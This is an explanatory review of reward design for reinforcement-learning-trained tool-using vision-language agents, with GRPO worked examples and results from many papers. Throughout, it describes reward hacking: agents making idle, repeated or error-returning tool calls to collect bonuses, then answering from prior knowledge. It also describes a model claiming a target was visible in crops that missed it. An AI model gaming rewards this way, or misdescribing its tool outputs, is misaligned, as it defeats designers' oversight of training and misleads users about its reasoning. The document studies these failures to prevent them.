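# Reward shaping against reward hacking in reinforcement learning for tool-using vision-language agents

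## Tool-using vision-language agents, their training and reward hacking

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. A tool-using agent is a vision-language model that can also call outside programs and use their output as it works towards an answer. The most common tool is crop-and-zoom, which enlarges a part of the image that the agent selects with a box. Other tools rotate or flip the image, run Python code or search the web. OpenAI's o3 model made this approach widely known in 2025 as "thinking with images". Research groups have since tried to reproduce it in open models, very often in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has seven billion parameters.

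Vision-language agents learn to use tools largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a reward function scores each attempt on criteria the designer chooses, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the function rewards only correct answers, the agent may stop calling tools. If it also rewards tool calls, the agent may learn to make calls that do nothing.

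Vision-language agents need tools because the model can take in only a limited amount of visual detail at once. *V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023) traced many errors to the vision encoder, the component that turns an image into input for the language model. Developers often train it on images of only 224 by 224 or 336 by 336 pixels and shrink larger photographs to fit, so small details disappear before the model can reason about them. *Divide, Conquer and Combine* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) found that the accuracy of four models fell steadily as the original photograph got larger. Newer encoders accept far more pixels but still have a limit.

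### One question from start to finish

Suppose a user uploads an 8,000 by 6,000 pixel photograph of a market street and asks which number is on the sign above the blue door. The sign measures 200 by 80 pixels. The photograph has 48 million pixels, but *Mini-o3* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe for imitating o3, caps each image at 2 million during training. Shrinking the photograph to that size divides each side by about 4.9, which leaves the sign at roughly 41 by 16 pixels. The door is still recognisable at that scale, but the number probably isn't readable.

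The agent then works in a loop of thought, action and observation. It first writes a thought, here that the sign is too small to read. It then writes an action, which is either a final answer or a crop call. A crop call specifies a box, given as fractions of the image's width and height, and a source, which can be the original photograph or any earlier crop. A call with the box (0.62, 0.40, 0.72, 0.50) cuts out a region of 800 by 600 pixels. A program outside the model executes the call and appends the crop to the conversation as the observation. The crop has 480,000 pixels and needs no shrinking, so the sign keeps its full 200 by 80 pixels. The agent reads the number and answers.

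A rollout is one complete attempt like this, including its reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer. If the box had missed the sign, the agent could have tried again. Lai and colleagues allow six turns per rollout in training and up to 32 in testing.

In real rollouts, a useful crop may include objects other than the target or leave the target out. *Four Tokens to Find Waldo* (2026) gives an example of each. In the first, the model answers a question about one bottle among several by cropping the labelled bottle together with its neighbours. In the second, it reads blurry text in a very large photograph by also cropping a clearer sign nearby. The crop of the sign helps even though the question is about something else, but a rule that counts a crop as useful only if it contains the target would not count it.

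Three benchmarks of such questions recur in this literature:

- V*, which Wu and Xie built, has 191 questions on high-resolution photographs, 115 of them about an attribute of a small object and 76 about the relative position of two objects.
- HR-Bench, which Wang and colleagues built, has 200 questions on photographs of about 8K resolution, with a second version that crops the same photographs to 4K around the relevant objects.
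- VisualProbe, which Lai and colleagues built, has 4,000 training questions and 500 test questions at three levels of difficulty, with small targets among many distracting objects.

The benchmarks differ considerably in how much room they leave for improvement. *LogT* (Fu, You and colleagues, 2026) lists o3 at 95.7% on V* but 32.1% on the hard part of VisualProbe, where *Deep But Reliable* (2025) notes that even people have trouble finding the target. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reaches 79.6% on V* without any tool, so a high score on V* is weak evidence that cropping helped an agent.

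### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

Training usually has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example rollouts token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Lai and colleagues wrote six examples by hand, prompted an existing model to imitate them on new questions, and kept about 6,000 rollouts that ended in a correct answer. Training then minimises

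$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question with its image, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that the model has to write and 0 for whatever a tool returned, as in the agent CodeVision by Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, most often with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts. The reward function gives rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

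$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts on the sign question are correct, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. These values use the population standard deviation. The sample form, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on.

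When rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantage of a right or wrong answer depends only on the fraction $q$ of correct rollouts, and *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) expresses it in terms of $q$. A right answer gets $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. Rare successes therefore get large advantages, such as +2.65 for a single correct rollout among eight. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the numerator is zero for every rollout and the model learns nothing from the question.

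The update itself maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

averaged over questions. Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of the rollout under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. A positive advantage pushes that ratio up and a negative one pushes it down, while the clipping removes the incentive to move it far in a single update. The same $A_i$ applies to everything the model wrote in the rollout, including every tool call.

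GRPO can strengthen only behaviour that already appears in the group of sampled rollouts, which is the main argument for starting with imitation. *DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tried to skip that stage. The model's early Python code often failed to run, and during training it stopped writing code and settled into short, direct answers. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem and attributes it to the reward. Early rollouts with code were right less often than direct answers, so training moved the model towards plain text. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did train a cropping agent by reinforcement learning alone, but had to select questions on which a good crop helps and add a bonus for successful rollouts that used one.

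Fu and colleagues separate the contributions of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fairly cleanly. They counted a response's tool use as accurate if at least one crop covered 80% or more of the target. After supervised fine-tuning on 7,100 example rollouts, 72% of the tool-requiring responses on V* met that standard; after reinforcement learning, 94% did. Average accuracy over seven test sets rose from 50.2% for the base model to 59.6% after fine-tuning and 67.3% after reinforcement learning.

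The fine-tuning examples can also do harm. *PixelEyes* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a newer Qwen model on the Mini-o3 rollouts lowered its accuracy on the hard part of VisualProbe from 34.9% to 24.5%, whereas a different set of examples raised it to 50.9%. The model trained on the Mini-o3 rollouts kept cropping identical or nested regions until it ran out of turns. Some wasteful tool use therefore begins before the reward is applied, and changing the reward would target the wrong stage of training.

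### Outcome rewards, shaping and hacking

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Lai and colleagues use an outcome reward in which a judge model (a separate model that scores outputs) compares the agent's wording with the reference answer.

In one of the two correct rollouts on the market street, the agent might crop the sign and read the number, while in the other it crops a patch of sky and guesses the number from the shops on either side. Both rollouts receive a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1.73. The update then makes the useless crop more likely as well as the useful one, because the reward doesn't depend on the crop. Hou and colleagues show a real case in which the agent cropped the wrong region and analysed it mistakenly but still answered correctly. They write that a reward on the final answer provides "no signal on which intermediate tool decisions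 mattered".

Hou and colleagues point out that comparison within a group implicitly assigns some credit to tool use, even though an outcome reward scores any two correct rollouts the same. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four used a crop and two were correct. If both correct answers came from the cropping rollouts, those four have an average advantage of +0.58 and the other four average −0.58, so training favours cropping. If each half produced one correct answer, both averages are zero and training favours neither. An outcome reward therefore reflects a tool's value only through a difference in success rates, and only on questions where the group contains both kinds of rollout. Where the model mostly succeeds without the tool, that difference is small.

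Reward shaping means adding reward terms for intermediate behaviour to guide learning. In general form,

$$R(\tau)=r_{\text{answer}}(\tau)+\sum_k w_k\, b_k(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the rollout, each $b_k$ measures one kind of behaviour, and the weight $w_k$ is positive for a bonus and negative for a penalty. The measured behaviour might be the presence of a call, the position of a box or the number of turns. GRPO then normalises the total exactly as before.

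An agent can also collect each added reward term without doing the task better. Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that the designer did not intend and that does not serve the task. The standard example is a boat-racing game in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* describes such failures as cases of optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants.

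The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a form of reward hacking specific to agents that call tools, which it names tool-call hacking. The agent meets the procedural requirement, for instance by running a search, and then answers from what it already knew. It need not intend to cheat. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) observes that successful cheating during training reinforces the behaviour. In GRPO, this happens when the rollout that cheated receives a positive advantage.

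Five shortcuts come up repeatedly with image tools:

- Idle calls return nothing of use, as when Hong and colleagues added a bonus for code and their model ended up writing one block per question, typically filled with placeholder comments.
- Repeated calls request the same region, or a slightly smaller part of it, again and again.
- Trying every tool in turn means, for example, rotating an image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees to collect whatever reward the correct rotation carries.
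- Oversized crops take in so much of the image that they contain the target without locating it.
- Avoiding tools altogether saves the agent the work of calling them, and Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, saw the share of rollouts with a crop fall from about 20% to about 2%.

The last item fits the definition of reward hacking least well. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the agent was rewarded for accuracy, and its accuracy rose as it stopped cropping. Whether it found a shortcut or learned to skip an unnecessary step depends on what the designer wanted the tool for.

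Training can also discourage tool use by accident. Rollouts with many tool calls are more likely to hit the turn limit, and plain GRPO gives those that do a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer. Lai and colleagues found that more than 20% of rollouts hit the limit early in training. They set the advantage of those rollouts to zero so that running out of turns would carry no penalty. Kim and colleagues used the same correction and tool use still collapsed, so the turn limit can't fully explain why training discourages it.

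### Five views and two disputes

Researchers disagree about what the reward should contain. The most direct approach is to reward or penalise the tool call itself, with a bonus where agents call tools too seldom and a penalty where they call them too often. The conditional bonus used by Zheng and colleagues is an example. Guo and colleagues instead mark which tools each question requires, reward those steps and penalise the exploits they have already seen. Hou and colleagues score the tool's output, using a judge model to decide whether the crop contains evidence relevant to the question. A stricter approach rewards a call only if it improves the answer, which requires a comparison with attempts made without the call. Other researchers keep the reward simple. Fu and colleagues reward only correctness and format and focus on improving the example rollouts, while Kim and colleagues add a term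 that keeps the rollouts varied but do not reward tool use itself.

The choice between these views depends largely on two factual disputes. The first is whether tool calls affect the answers. If an agent would have given the same answer without its crops, a bonus for cropping increases cropping without improving the answer, and a fall in tool use does no harm. The second is whether penalties stop reward hacking or only change its form. A penalty covers a behaviour that the designer has already noticed, and training then continues to favour whichever remaining behaviour scores best.

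## Paying agents to call tools

Untrained models use tools badly, and the case for a tool bonus starts there. In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B two visual operations, a crop for images and a frame selector for video, and described them in the prompt. The model used one in 20.2% of its rollouts. Of those rollouts, 40.6% hit an execution error, 36.2% ended in a wrong answer, and 23.2% ended in a correct one. When the model reasoned in text alone, 49.5% of its answers were correct.

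Given these numbers, an outcome reward discourages tool use. The average reward over all rollouts is about 0.44, so tool rollouts are on average 0.21 below it and text rollouts 0.05 above. These averages pool easy and hard questions, so the gap on any one question may be smaller. As training makes tool rollouts rarer, the model gets less practice with the tool and stays bad at using it. Su and colleagues call this a "learning trap". They add that many training questions don't need the tool, so the model loses little by giving it up.

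Imitation alone doesn't keep a model using tools during reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 7,500 example rollouts, 5,500 of them with visual operations, which raised its rate of tool use to about 55%. When they switched to reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, the rate fell to zero within 240 gradient steps.

An outcome reward reflects how useful a tool is at the model's current level of skill, but the designer cares about how useful it will be after practice. A bonus for tool use can make up for the reward the agent loses while practicing. This is a good reason to give the bonus early in training, but not to keep it once the agent is competent.

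### A bonus for correct answers that used a tool

In the DeepEyes reward, Zheng and colleagues pay the bonus only if the answer is correct and the rollout contains at least one crop:

$$R(\tau)=R_{\text{acc}}(\tau)+R_{\text{format}}(\tau)+\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{acc}}(\tau)>0]\;R_{\text{tool}}(\tau)$$

Here $R_{\text{acc}}$ scores the final answer, $R_{\text{format}}$ penalises badly structured output and $R_{\text{tool}}$ is the bonus. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the agent receives the bonus only when the condition holds.

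The paper gives no numerical weights, so suppose that a correct answer earns 1, the bonus is 0.5 and every rollout has the right format. Take eight rollouts on the street-sign question, two of each possible kind. Their GRPO advantages under three rewards are:

| Rollout | No bonus | Bonus for any crop | Bonus for a crop with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a crop | +1.00 | +1.34 | +1.35 |
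| Correct, no crop | +1.00 | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, with a crop | −1.00 | −0.45 | −0.96 |
| Wrong, no crop | −1.00 | −1.34 | −0.96 |

The unconditional bonus favours cropping whether the answer is right or wrong, while the gated one favours it only among right answers. They differ most on a question that the agent always gets wrong. The unconditional bonus is then the only reward available, so training reinforces cropping whether or not it helps. With the gated bonus, every rollout scores zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

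Zheng and colleagues trained the agent under three reward schemes. Without a bonus, it soon stopped cropping. With the unconditional bonus, it kept cropping at a low, flat rate. With the gated bonus, the number of crops gradually rose. The gated bonus pays nothing extra for a second crop, so the rise suggests that additional crops were helping some answers.

The accuracy results are harder to interpret. The gated bonus scored 90.1% on V*, against 87.4% for each of the other two rewards, a difference of five questions out of 191. On HR-Bench, it beat the unconditional bonus by 3.0 points at 4K and 0.8 at 8K. The run without a bonus scored far lower on HR-Bench, with 53.4% at 4K and 55.4% at 8K, which looks like strong evidence for rewarding tool calls.

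A fourth run in the same paper weakens that evidence. Zheng and colleagues also trained the model on the same questions with text reasoning only, and it scored 88.5% on V*, 75.4% at 4K and 60.8% at 8K. An agent that has stopped cropping ought to perform about as well as a model that never cropped, yet the agent that stopped scored 22 points lower at 4K. Something besides the loss of the tool probably went wrong in that agent's run. Compared with text-only training, the agent rewarded for calling tools gained 1.6 points on V*, lost 0.3 at 4K and gained 11.8 at 8K. The 8K gain is inflated because text-only training had lowered that score from the base model's 65.3%.

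A gated bonus is also weakest at the start of training, when the agent most needs it. Based on the averages in *Pixel Reasoner*, 77% of tool rollouts fail and would receive no bonus. For tool rollouts to match the average reward of text rollouts, the gated bonus would have to be about 1.13, more than the reward for the answer itself. An unconditional bonus of 0.26 would be enough.

This is presumably why the choice of questions mattered so much in DeepEyes, which skips fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues dropped questions that the base model always or never answered correctly. Of the remaining visual search questions, they kept only those the model could solve when shown the correct region. Training on unfiltered visual search questions raised the HR-Bench 4K score only from 68.8% to 68.9%, while training on the filtered ones raised it to 74.1%.

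### A bonus that stops when tool use is common

Su and colleagues pay for tool use whether or not the answer is correct, but only on questions where it is still rare. Their curiosity reward is

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+\alpha\,\max\big(H-\mathrm{RaPR}(x),\,0\big)\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{PR}}(y)+\beta\,\min\big(N-n_{\text{vo}}(y),\,0\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the outcome reward for response $y$ to question $x$. $\mathrm{RaPR}(x)$, the rate of pixel-space reasoning, is the share of rollouts on that question that use a visual operation. $\mathbb{1}_{\text{PR}}(y)$ is 1 if this particular rollout uses one, and $n_{\text{vo}}(y)$ counts its operations. The formula comes from a constrained problem: maximise accuracy while at least a fraction $H$ of rollouts use the tool and no rollout uses it more than $N$ times. Each added term is zero when its constraint holds. The settings are $H=0.3$, $N=1$, $\alpha=0.5$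 and $\beta=0.05$, with eight rollouts per question.

If one of the eight rollouts uses a crop, the rate is 0.125 and that rollout gets a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125) = 0.0875, the largest possible. If two do, the rate is 0.25 and each gets 0.025. If three or more do, the rate exceeds 0.3 and there is no bonus. Every operation after the first incurs a penalty of 0.05.

When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the advantages depend almost entirely on correctness. Suppose two of eight rollouts crop. The first crops once and answers correctly, for a reward of 1.025. The second crops three times and answers wrongly, for a reward of 0.025 − 0.10 = −0.075. The other six answer directly, three correctly and three wrongly. The advantages are +1.04 for the correct rollout with one crop, +0.99 for each correct direct answer, −0.96 for each wrong direct answer and −1.11 for the wrong rollout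 with three crops.

When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the bonus alone determines the advantages. If one rollout made a single crop and the others made none, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The tiny bonus has this large an effect because it is the only difference in reward within the group, and GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also tiny.

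Over training, the rate of tool use fell for about 50 steps, stayed flat for roughly 150 and then climbed to around 80%. This is the best evidence for the practice argument, because at 80% the bonus is zero on most questions and so can't be what sustains tool use. The trained agent's tool use also varied by task, from 58% of questions on a counting benchmark to 79% on V*. Adding the bonus to the same training raised accuracy modestly, from 81.1% to 84.3% on V* and by 2.5 points on average over four benchmarks.

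The shrinking bonus failed to prevent reward hacking in one of Su and colleagues' own runs, although they argue that it does prevent it. For that run, they left out the fine-tuning examples that show recovery from a bad crop. Tool use rose at first, and so did the share of failed operations. The agent issued calls that returned error messages, ignored them and worked out the answer in text, so it received both the bonus and the reward for correctness. It ended up less accurate on all four benchmarks than the agent trained without a bonus. Keeping the recovery examples avoided the problem under the same reward formula.

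### Gates and caps in text agents

Work on text agents separates the effect of the gate from the effect of the bonus more cleanly. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a judge model that compares two long answers and can search an encyclopedia, scientific papers or medical literature before it picks the better one. The reward is

$$R=R_{\text{EM}}+\mathrm{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})\cdot\lambda\cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

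where $R_{\text{EM}}$ scores the verdict, $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 for choosing an appropriate search tool and $\lambda$ is 0.5. They define the sign factor as 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict with the right tool therefore earns 1.5, and a wrong verdict earns nothing for its search.

With the outcome reward alone, the judge model avoided searching, wrote shorter responses and became less accurate, a pattern Hu and colleagues call "lazy searching". When they kept the tool reward but removed the gate, the model searched excessively in both training and evaluation. Doubling $\lambda$ to 1 made no statistically significant difference, so in this setting the gate mattered more than the size of the bonus.

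A cap is the other safeguard. Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, trained agents that solve competition mathematics with a Python interpreter. Leaving aside a small format term, their reward is

$$R=R_{\text{outcome}}+\mu(t)\cdot\min(1,\;0.1\,n)$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is +1 for success and −1 for failure, $n$ is the number of valid tool-call turns and $\mu(t)$ is a weight that depends on the training step $t$. At full weight, a wrong answer after ten or more calls scores −1 + 1 = 0, while a correct answer with no calls scores +1. No quantity of calls can lift a failure above a success. Without the cap, 21 calls would do it.

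The cap fixes the ranking of finished rollouts, but an agent that keeps calling may never finish. Qin and colleagues found that with a constant bonus, the agent learned to use the interpreter, but its calls then filled its limited context and left no room to submit an answer. Without the bonus, the agent's early code failed on missing imports and undefined variables, and it went back to reasoning in text.

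They therefore fade the bonus out over the first 200 steps:

$$\mu(t)=\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\pi t/200)\big)$$

The bonus has a weight of 1 at the start, 0.5 at step 100 and 0 from step 200 onwards, which fits the idea of rewarding tool calls only as practice. Adding this bonus raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 56.9% to 60.1%, but lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's success rate in a simulated household from 90.6% to 85.2%.

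### Paying for every call

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PyVision-RL*, combine a gate with a payment per call for an agent that manipulates images by writing Python:

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+0.1\cdot n_{\text{tc}}\cdot\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{acc}}=1]$$

A correct answer earns a reward of 1.1 after one call and 1.3 after three, while a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of the number of calls. The bonus has no explicit cap, but a limit of four turns in training keeps it small. It grows with each call to encourage sustained interaction, whereas DeepEyes gives the same bonus for one crop as for five.

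When Zhao, Lin and colleagues set the coefficient on the tool-call bonus to zero, the number of calls dropped quickly and stayed low. Without the bonus, average performance over seven benchmarks was slightly better early in training but worse after step 500, so anyone who stopped the experiment early would have chosen the wrong reward. A limit of four turns also had no early advantage over a limit of two, but led by 1.93 points at step 600.

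Rewarding each tool call can give a correct rollout a negative advantage because others in its group made more calls, a side effect that Zhao, Lin and colleagues measured directly. If seven correct rollouts make three calls each and an eighth correct rollout makes one, the mean reward is 1.275. The eighth scores 1.1, which is 0.175 below the mean, so training makes the shorter solution less likely. With these call counts, this can happen only if at least seven of the eight rollouts are correct, because two or more wrong answers would pull the mean well below 1.1.

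Zhao, Lin and colleagues reduce this problem with two changes to GRPO. They subtract the group mean but no longer divide by the standard deviation, so a small bonus stays small. They also generate more groups than they need and train on those with the largest standard deviation in reward. The group in the example has a standard deviation of 0.07, while a group with half its answers wrong has one above 0.5, so groups like the example tend to be discarded. This sharply reduced the share of correct rollouts with negative advantages.

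The finished agent scored 88.7% on V*, 78.1% on HR-Bench 4K and 74.3% on HR-Bench 8K. Mini-o3, which Lai and colleagues trained without any tool bonus, scored 88.2%, 77.5% and 73.3%. The two projects differ in tools and data, but their similar scores suggest that an agent can learn sustained tool use without a bonus.

### Idle calls on easy questions

A bonus given only for correct answers can still reward tool calls that didn't contribute to them. Suppose the model can already read a street sign in the full photograph. All eight rollouts are correct, and four of them crop a patch of sky. Under the DeepEyes reward with a bonus of 0.5, those four earn 1.5 and the others earn 1.0. The advantages are +1 for the rollouts that crop the sky and −1 for those that answer directly.

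A smaller bonus doesn't help, because the standard deviation that GRPO divides by shrinks with it. With a bonus of 0.01, the advantages are still +1 and −1. If seven of the eight rollouts crop the sky, the one that answered directly gets −2.65. An outcome reward would have taught the model nothing from this question, but the gated bonus teaches it to crop. The curiosity reward gives no bonus once three of the eight rollouts use the tool, and the *PyVision-RL* changes shrink the effect. The DeepEyes formula with standard GRPO has neither that cutoff nor those changes.

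As training goes on, the model can answer more questions without tools. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, repeated the DeepEyes training and tested the model without tools at intervals. Its tool-free accuracy rose by 11.4 points on V*, to 83.3%, and by 4.2 points on HR-Bench 4K, to 73.5%, yet it still called tools frequently when it had them. A filter that selects suitable questions before training therefore goes out of date. By the end of training, the model's responses described the target as visible in every first crop, including crops that missed it completely.

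In the same study, the released DeepEyes model called tools on more than 94% of questions. Using tools lowered its score on V* and raised it by 1.4 points on HR-Bench 8K. For Pixel Reasoner, tools raised the score by 2.6 points on V* and lowered it by 1.1 on HR-Bench 8K. Zheng and colleagues had reported that in the last phase of DeepEyes training, the agent crops only when it needs to. A rate above 94% makes that unlikely, and the saving they observed probably came from fewer crops per question.

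Removing the tools from a finished agent doesn't show what it learned by using them, so the bonus may still have helped during training. The 8K results give this some support. Without its tools, DeepEyes lost only 1.4 points there and still scored around 71%, well above both the base model and the model trained on text alone. Practice with crops may have improved how the model reads a whole photograph, in which case most of the calls the finished agent still makes are unnecessary. Kim and colleagues tried this kind of bonus on spatial reasoning and likewise got constant tool calls and only a marginal gain in accuracy.

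The objection has less force when the model needs the tool. Hu and colleagues' judge model in *OPENREWARD* reached 91.3% accuracy, while one they trained on the same data without search reached 68.0%. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so some idle searches still earn the bonus, but a useful search makes a correct verdict considerably more likely.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues try to create the same condition for images by changing the questions during training. They periodically test the current model on each question, both with the whole image alone and with the correct crop supplied, and keep the question only if the crop raises accuracy by a set margin. They also reward correct direct answers to questions that the model can answer reliably without the tool, which is the reverse of a tool bonus. Their agent scored 90.1% on V* and 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K. Zheng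 and colleagues report 90.1% and 72.6% for DeepEyes.

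## Charging agents for extra tool calls

A call penalty deducts reward for tool calls to discourage idle ones. The most obvious reason to use one is that the agent has to wait for each call to run, and every crop or web page that comes back adds tokens for the model to process. With an outcome reward alone, a correct answer earns 1 whether the agent made one call or six, so the agent has no reason to stop at one.

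*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) measured tool use in text models trained with an outcome reward. A seven-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 tool-call turns to 6.8 during training. The trained models also exceeded the paper's generous estimate of the maximum number of calls needed, which was the largest number that a model needed for a correct answer before reinforcement learning.

In *Pixel Reasoner*, the same kind of reward drove tool use to zero, probably because the untrained agent did worse with its tools than without them. Once an agent gets more answers right with a tool, training makes it use the tool more, and nothing in the reward limits the increase. A call penalty therefore suits an agent that can already use its tools, but while an agent is still learning, the penalty adds to a pressure against tool use that may already be too strong.

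Competent vision agents seem to make more tool calls than they need. Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026), in *R²*, sorted the questions in seven benchmarks by whether a model could benefit from visual tools. The tools helped on at most 12.44% of the questions in any benchmark, made little difference on most of the others, and did harm on some. Agents trained with the paper's method made 12.39% fewer calls than agents trained with ordinary GRPO, at similar accuracy, but probably still made many unnecessary calls.

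### The fewest calls that still succeed

In *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) assume that every question has an optimal number of tool calls for a given model, which is the smallest number that lets the model answer correctly. This number is zero for some questions. Among correct rollouts, the one with the fewest calls should therefore receive the highest reward.

Nobody knows the optimal number in advance, so the method uses the fewest calls in any correct rollout so far and lowers the figure when a later rollout does better. Call that figure $n$, the number of calls in the current rollout $m$, and the maximum number allowed $c$. In simplified form, the reward under GRPO is

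$$R=r_{\text{correct}}\cdot r_{\text{tool}},\qquad r_{\text{tool}}=\begin{cases}\cos\!\big(\tfrac{m\pi}{2m+c}\big) & \text{if } n=0\\[4pt] \sin\!\big(\tfrac{m\pi}{m+n}\big) & \text{if } n>0\end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct rollout with exactly $n$ calls earns 1. With a limit of four calls and a minimum of zero or one, the first unnecessary call lowers the reward to 0.87, the second to 0.71 and the third to 0.59.

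Suppose four of eight rollouts on the street-sign question are correct, two after one crop each, one after two crops and one after four. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0.87 and 0.59, and the wrong rollouts get 0. The advantages are +1.27 for each one-crop success, +0.97 for the two-crop success, +0.35 for the four-crop success and −0.96 for each failure. Training therefore still reinforces the four-crop solution, but less than the shorter ones.

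When Wang, Qian and colleagues tried adding the two terms instead of multiplying them, the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. A wrong answer with no calls can still earn the full efficiency score under addition, but it earns nothing under multiplication. This protection weakens if $r_{\text{correct}}$ also includes credit for format, which they allow. A wrong but well-formatted answer then earns more the fewer calls the agent makes, so training can teach the agent to give up sooner on questions it keeps failing.

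A lucky guess can also set the minimum number of tool calls for a question. Suppose seven of eight rollouts crop the sign once and read it, while the eighth guesses the right number without cropping. The minimum is then zero, so the guess earns a reward of 1 and each rollout that cropped earns 0.87. Their advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, respectively. Over many rollouts this effect matters less, because a guess usually earns nothing. One crop still increases expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 15% in relative terms, for example from 60% to 70%.

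The experiments compare this reward with two earlier methods that use an outcome reward, Search-R1 for answering questions with a search engine and ToRL for mathematics with code. The search rows below use PPO, the algorithm GRPO is derived from, with a version of the penalty that depends only on $m$.

| Agent and test | Accuracy with outcome reward | Accuracy with optimal-call reward | Calls per question |
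|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 7B, Natural Questions | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 → 1.04 |
| Search, 3B, Natural Questions | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 → 1.01 |
| Code, 7B, AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 → 0.7 |
| Code, 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.2 → 1.1 |

The larger search agent made about two thirds fewer calls with almost no loss of accuracy, which is the best evidence for penalties in this literature. The smaller one lost nearly five points under PPO but gained four under GRPO. The small code agent's drop is a single question, since the competition has only 30. On 2Wiki, whose questions need facts from several pages and often more than one search, the larger search agent's accuracy under GRPO fell from 34.0% to 31.1% as its calls fell from 2.52 to 0.94.

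The search results can't be attributed to the reward alone, because Wang, Qian and colleagues also changed the prompt in those runs to tell the model to search only when necessary. They didn't change the code prompt, and code calls still fell by 41% to 67%. Their main measure, tool productivity, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls, so it can rise while accuracy falls. The smaller search agent's tool productivity rose by 51% even though it answered fewer questions correctly.

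They also argue for penalties because a model that relies on tools gets too little practice at reasoning for itself, which they call cognitive offloading. The larger code agent's results fit this idea, since it kept its score with a third of the calls. But the results would be the same if the agent had only dropped calls that never mattered.

### A flat charge for searching

Vision agents that search the web are the closest visual counterpart. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MMSearch-R1*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B two tools. One submits the question's image to a search engine and returns five visually similar pages, and the other takes a text query and returns summaries of up to five pages. The agent may search at most twice before it has to answer. It learned by GRPO without any example rollouts, under the reward

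$$R=0.9\cdot r_{\text{acc}}\cdot P+0.1\cdot r_{\text{format}}$$

where $P$ is 0.9 if the rollout used any search and 1 otherwise. A well-formatted correct answer earns 1.0 without a search and 0.91 with one, while a wrong answer earns 0.1 either way. (The 2025 version gives the factor as 0.1, which would wipe out most of the reward for any answer that used a search. The 2026 conference version corrects it to 0.9 but prints the weights of accuracy and format the wrong way round.)

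Unlike the optimal-call reward, this penalty does not grow when the agent searches a second time, and it does not depend on other rollouts. Searching raises the expected reward whenever it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than about 11% of its previous value. The untrained model answered 21.9% of the test questions correctly on its own and 51.6% when the researchers made it search twice, so on an average question the penalty is far too small to deter a useful search.

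The charge matters mainly on questions that the agent can answer correctly with or without searching. If all eight rollouts are correct and four searched, GRPO gives those four an advantage of −1 and the others +1. The tool bonus in DeepEyes had the opposite effect on such questions. If every correct rollout searched, the charge can't favour a correct direct answer because the group doesn't contain one.

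That may explain why the penalty worked only with balanced training data. Wu and colleagues trained a first model, used it to find questions it could answer without searching, and built a training set of about 1,600 such questions and 3,400 that required a search. The search rate quickly approached 100% when they removed the penalty, and also when they kept the penalty but removed the balancing.

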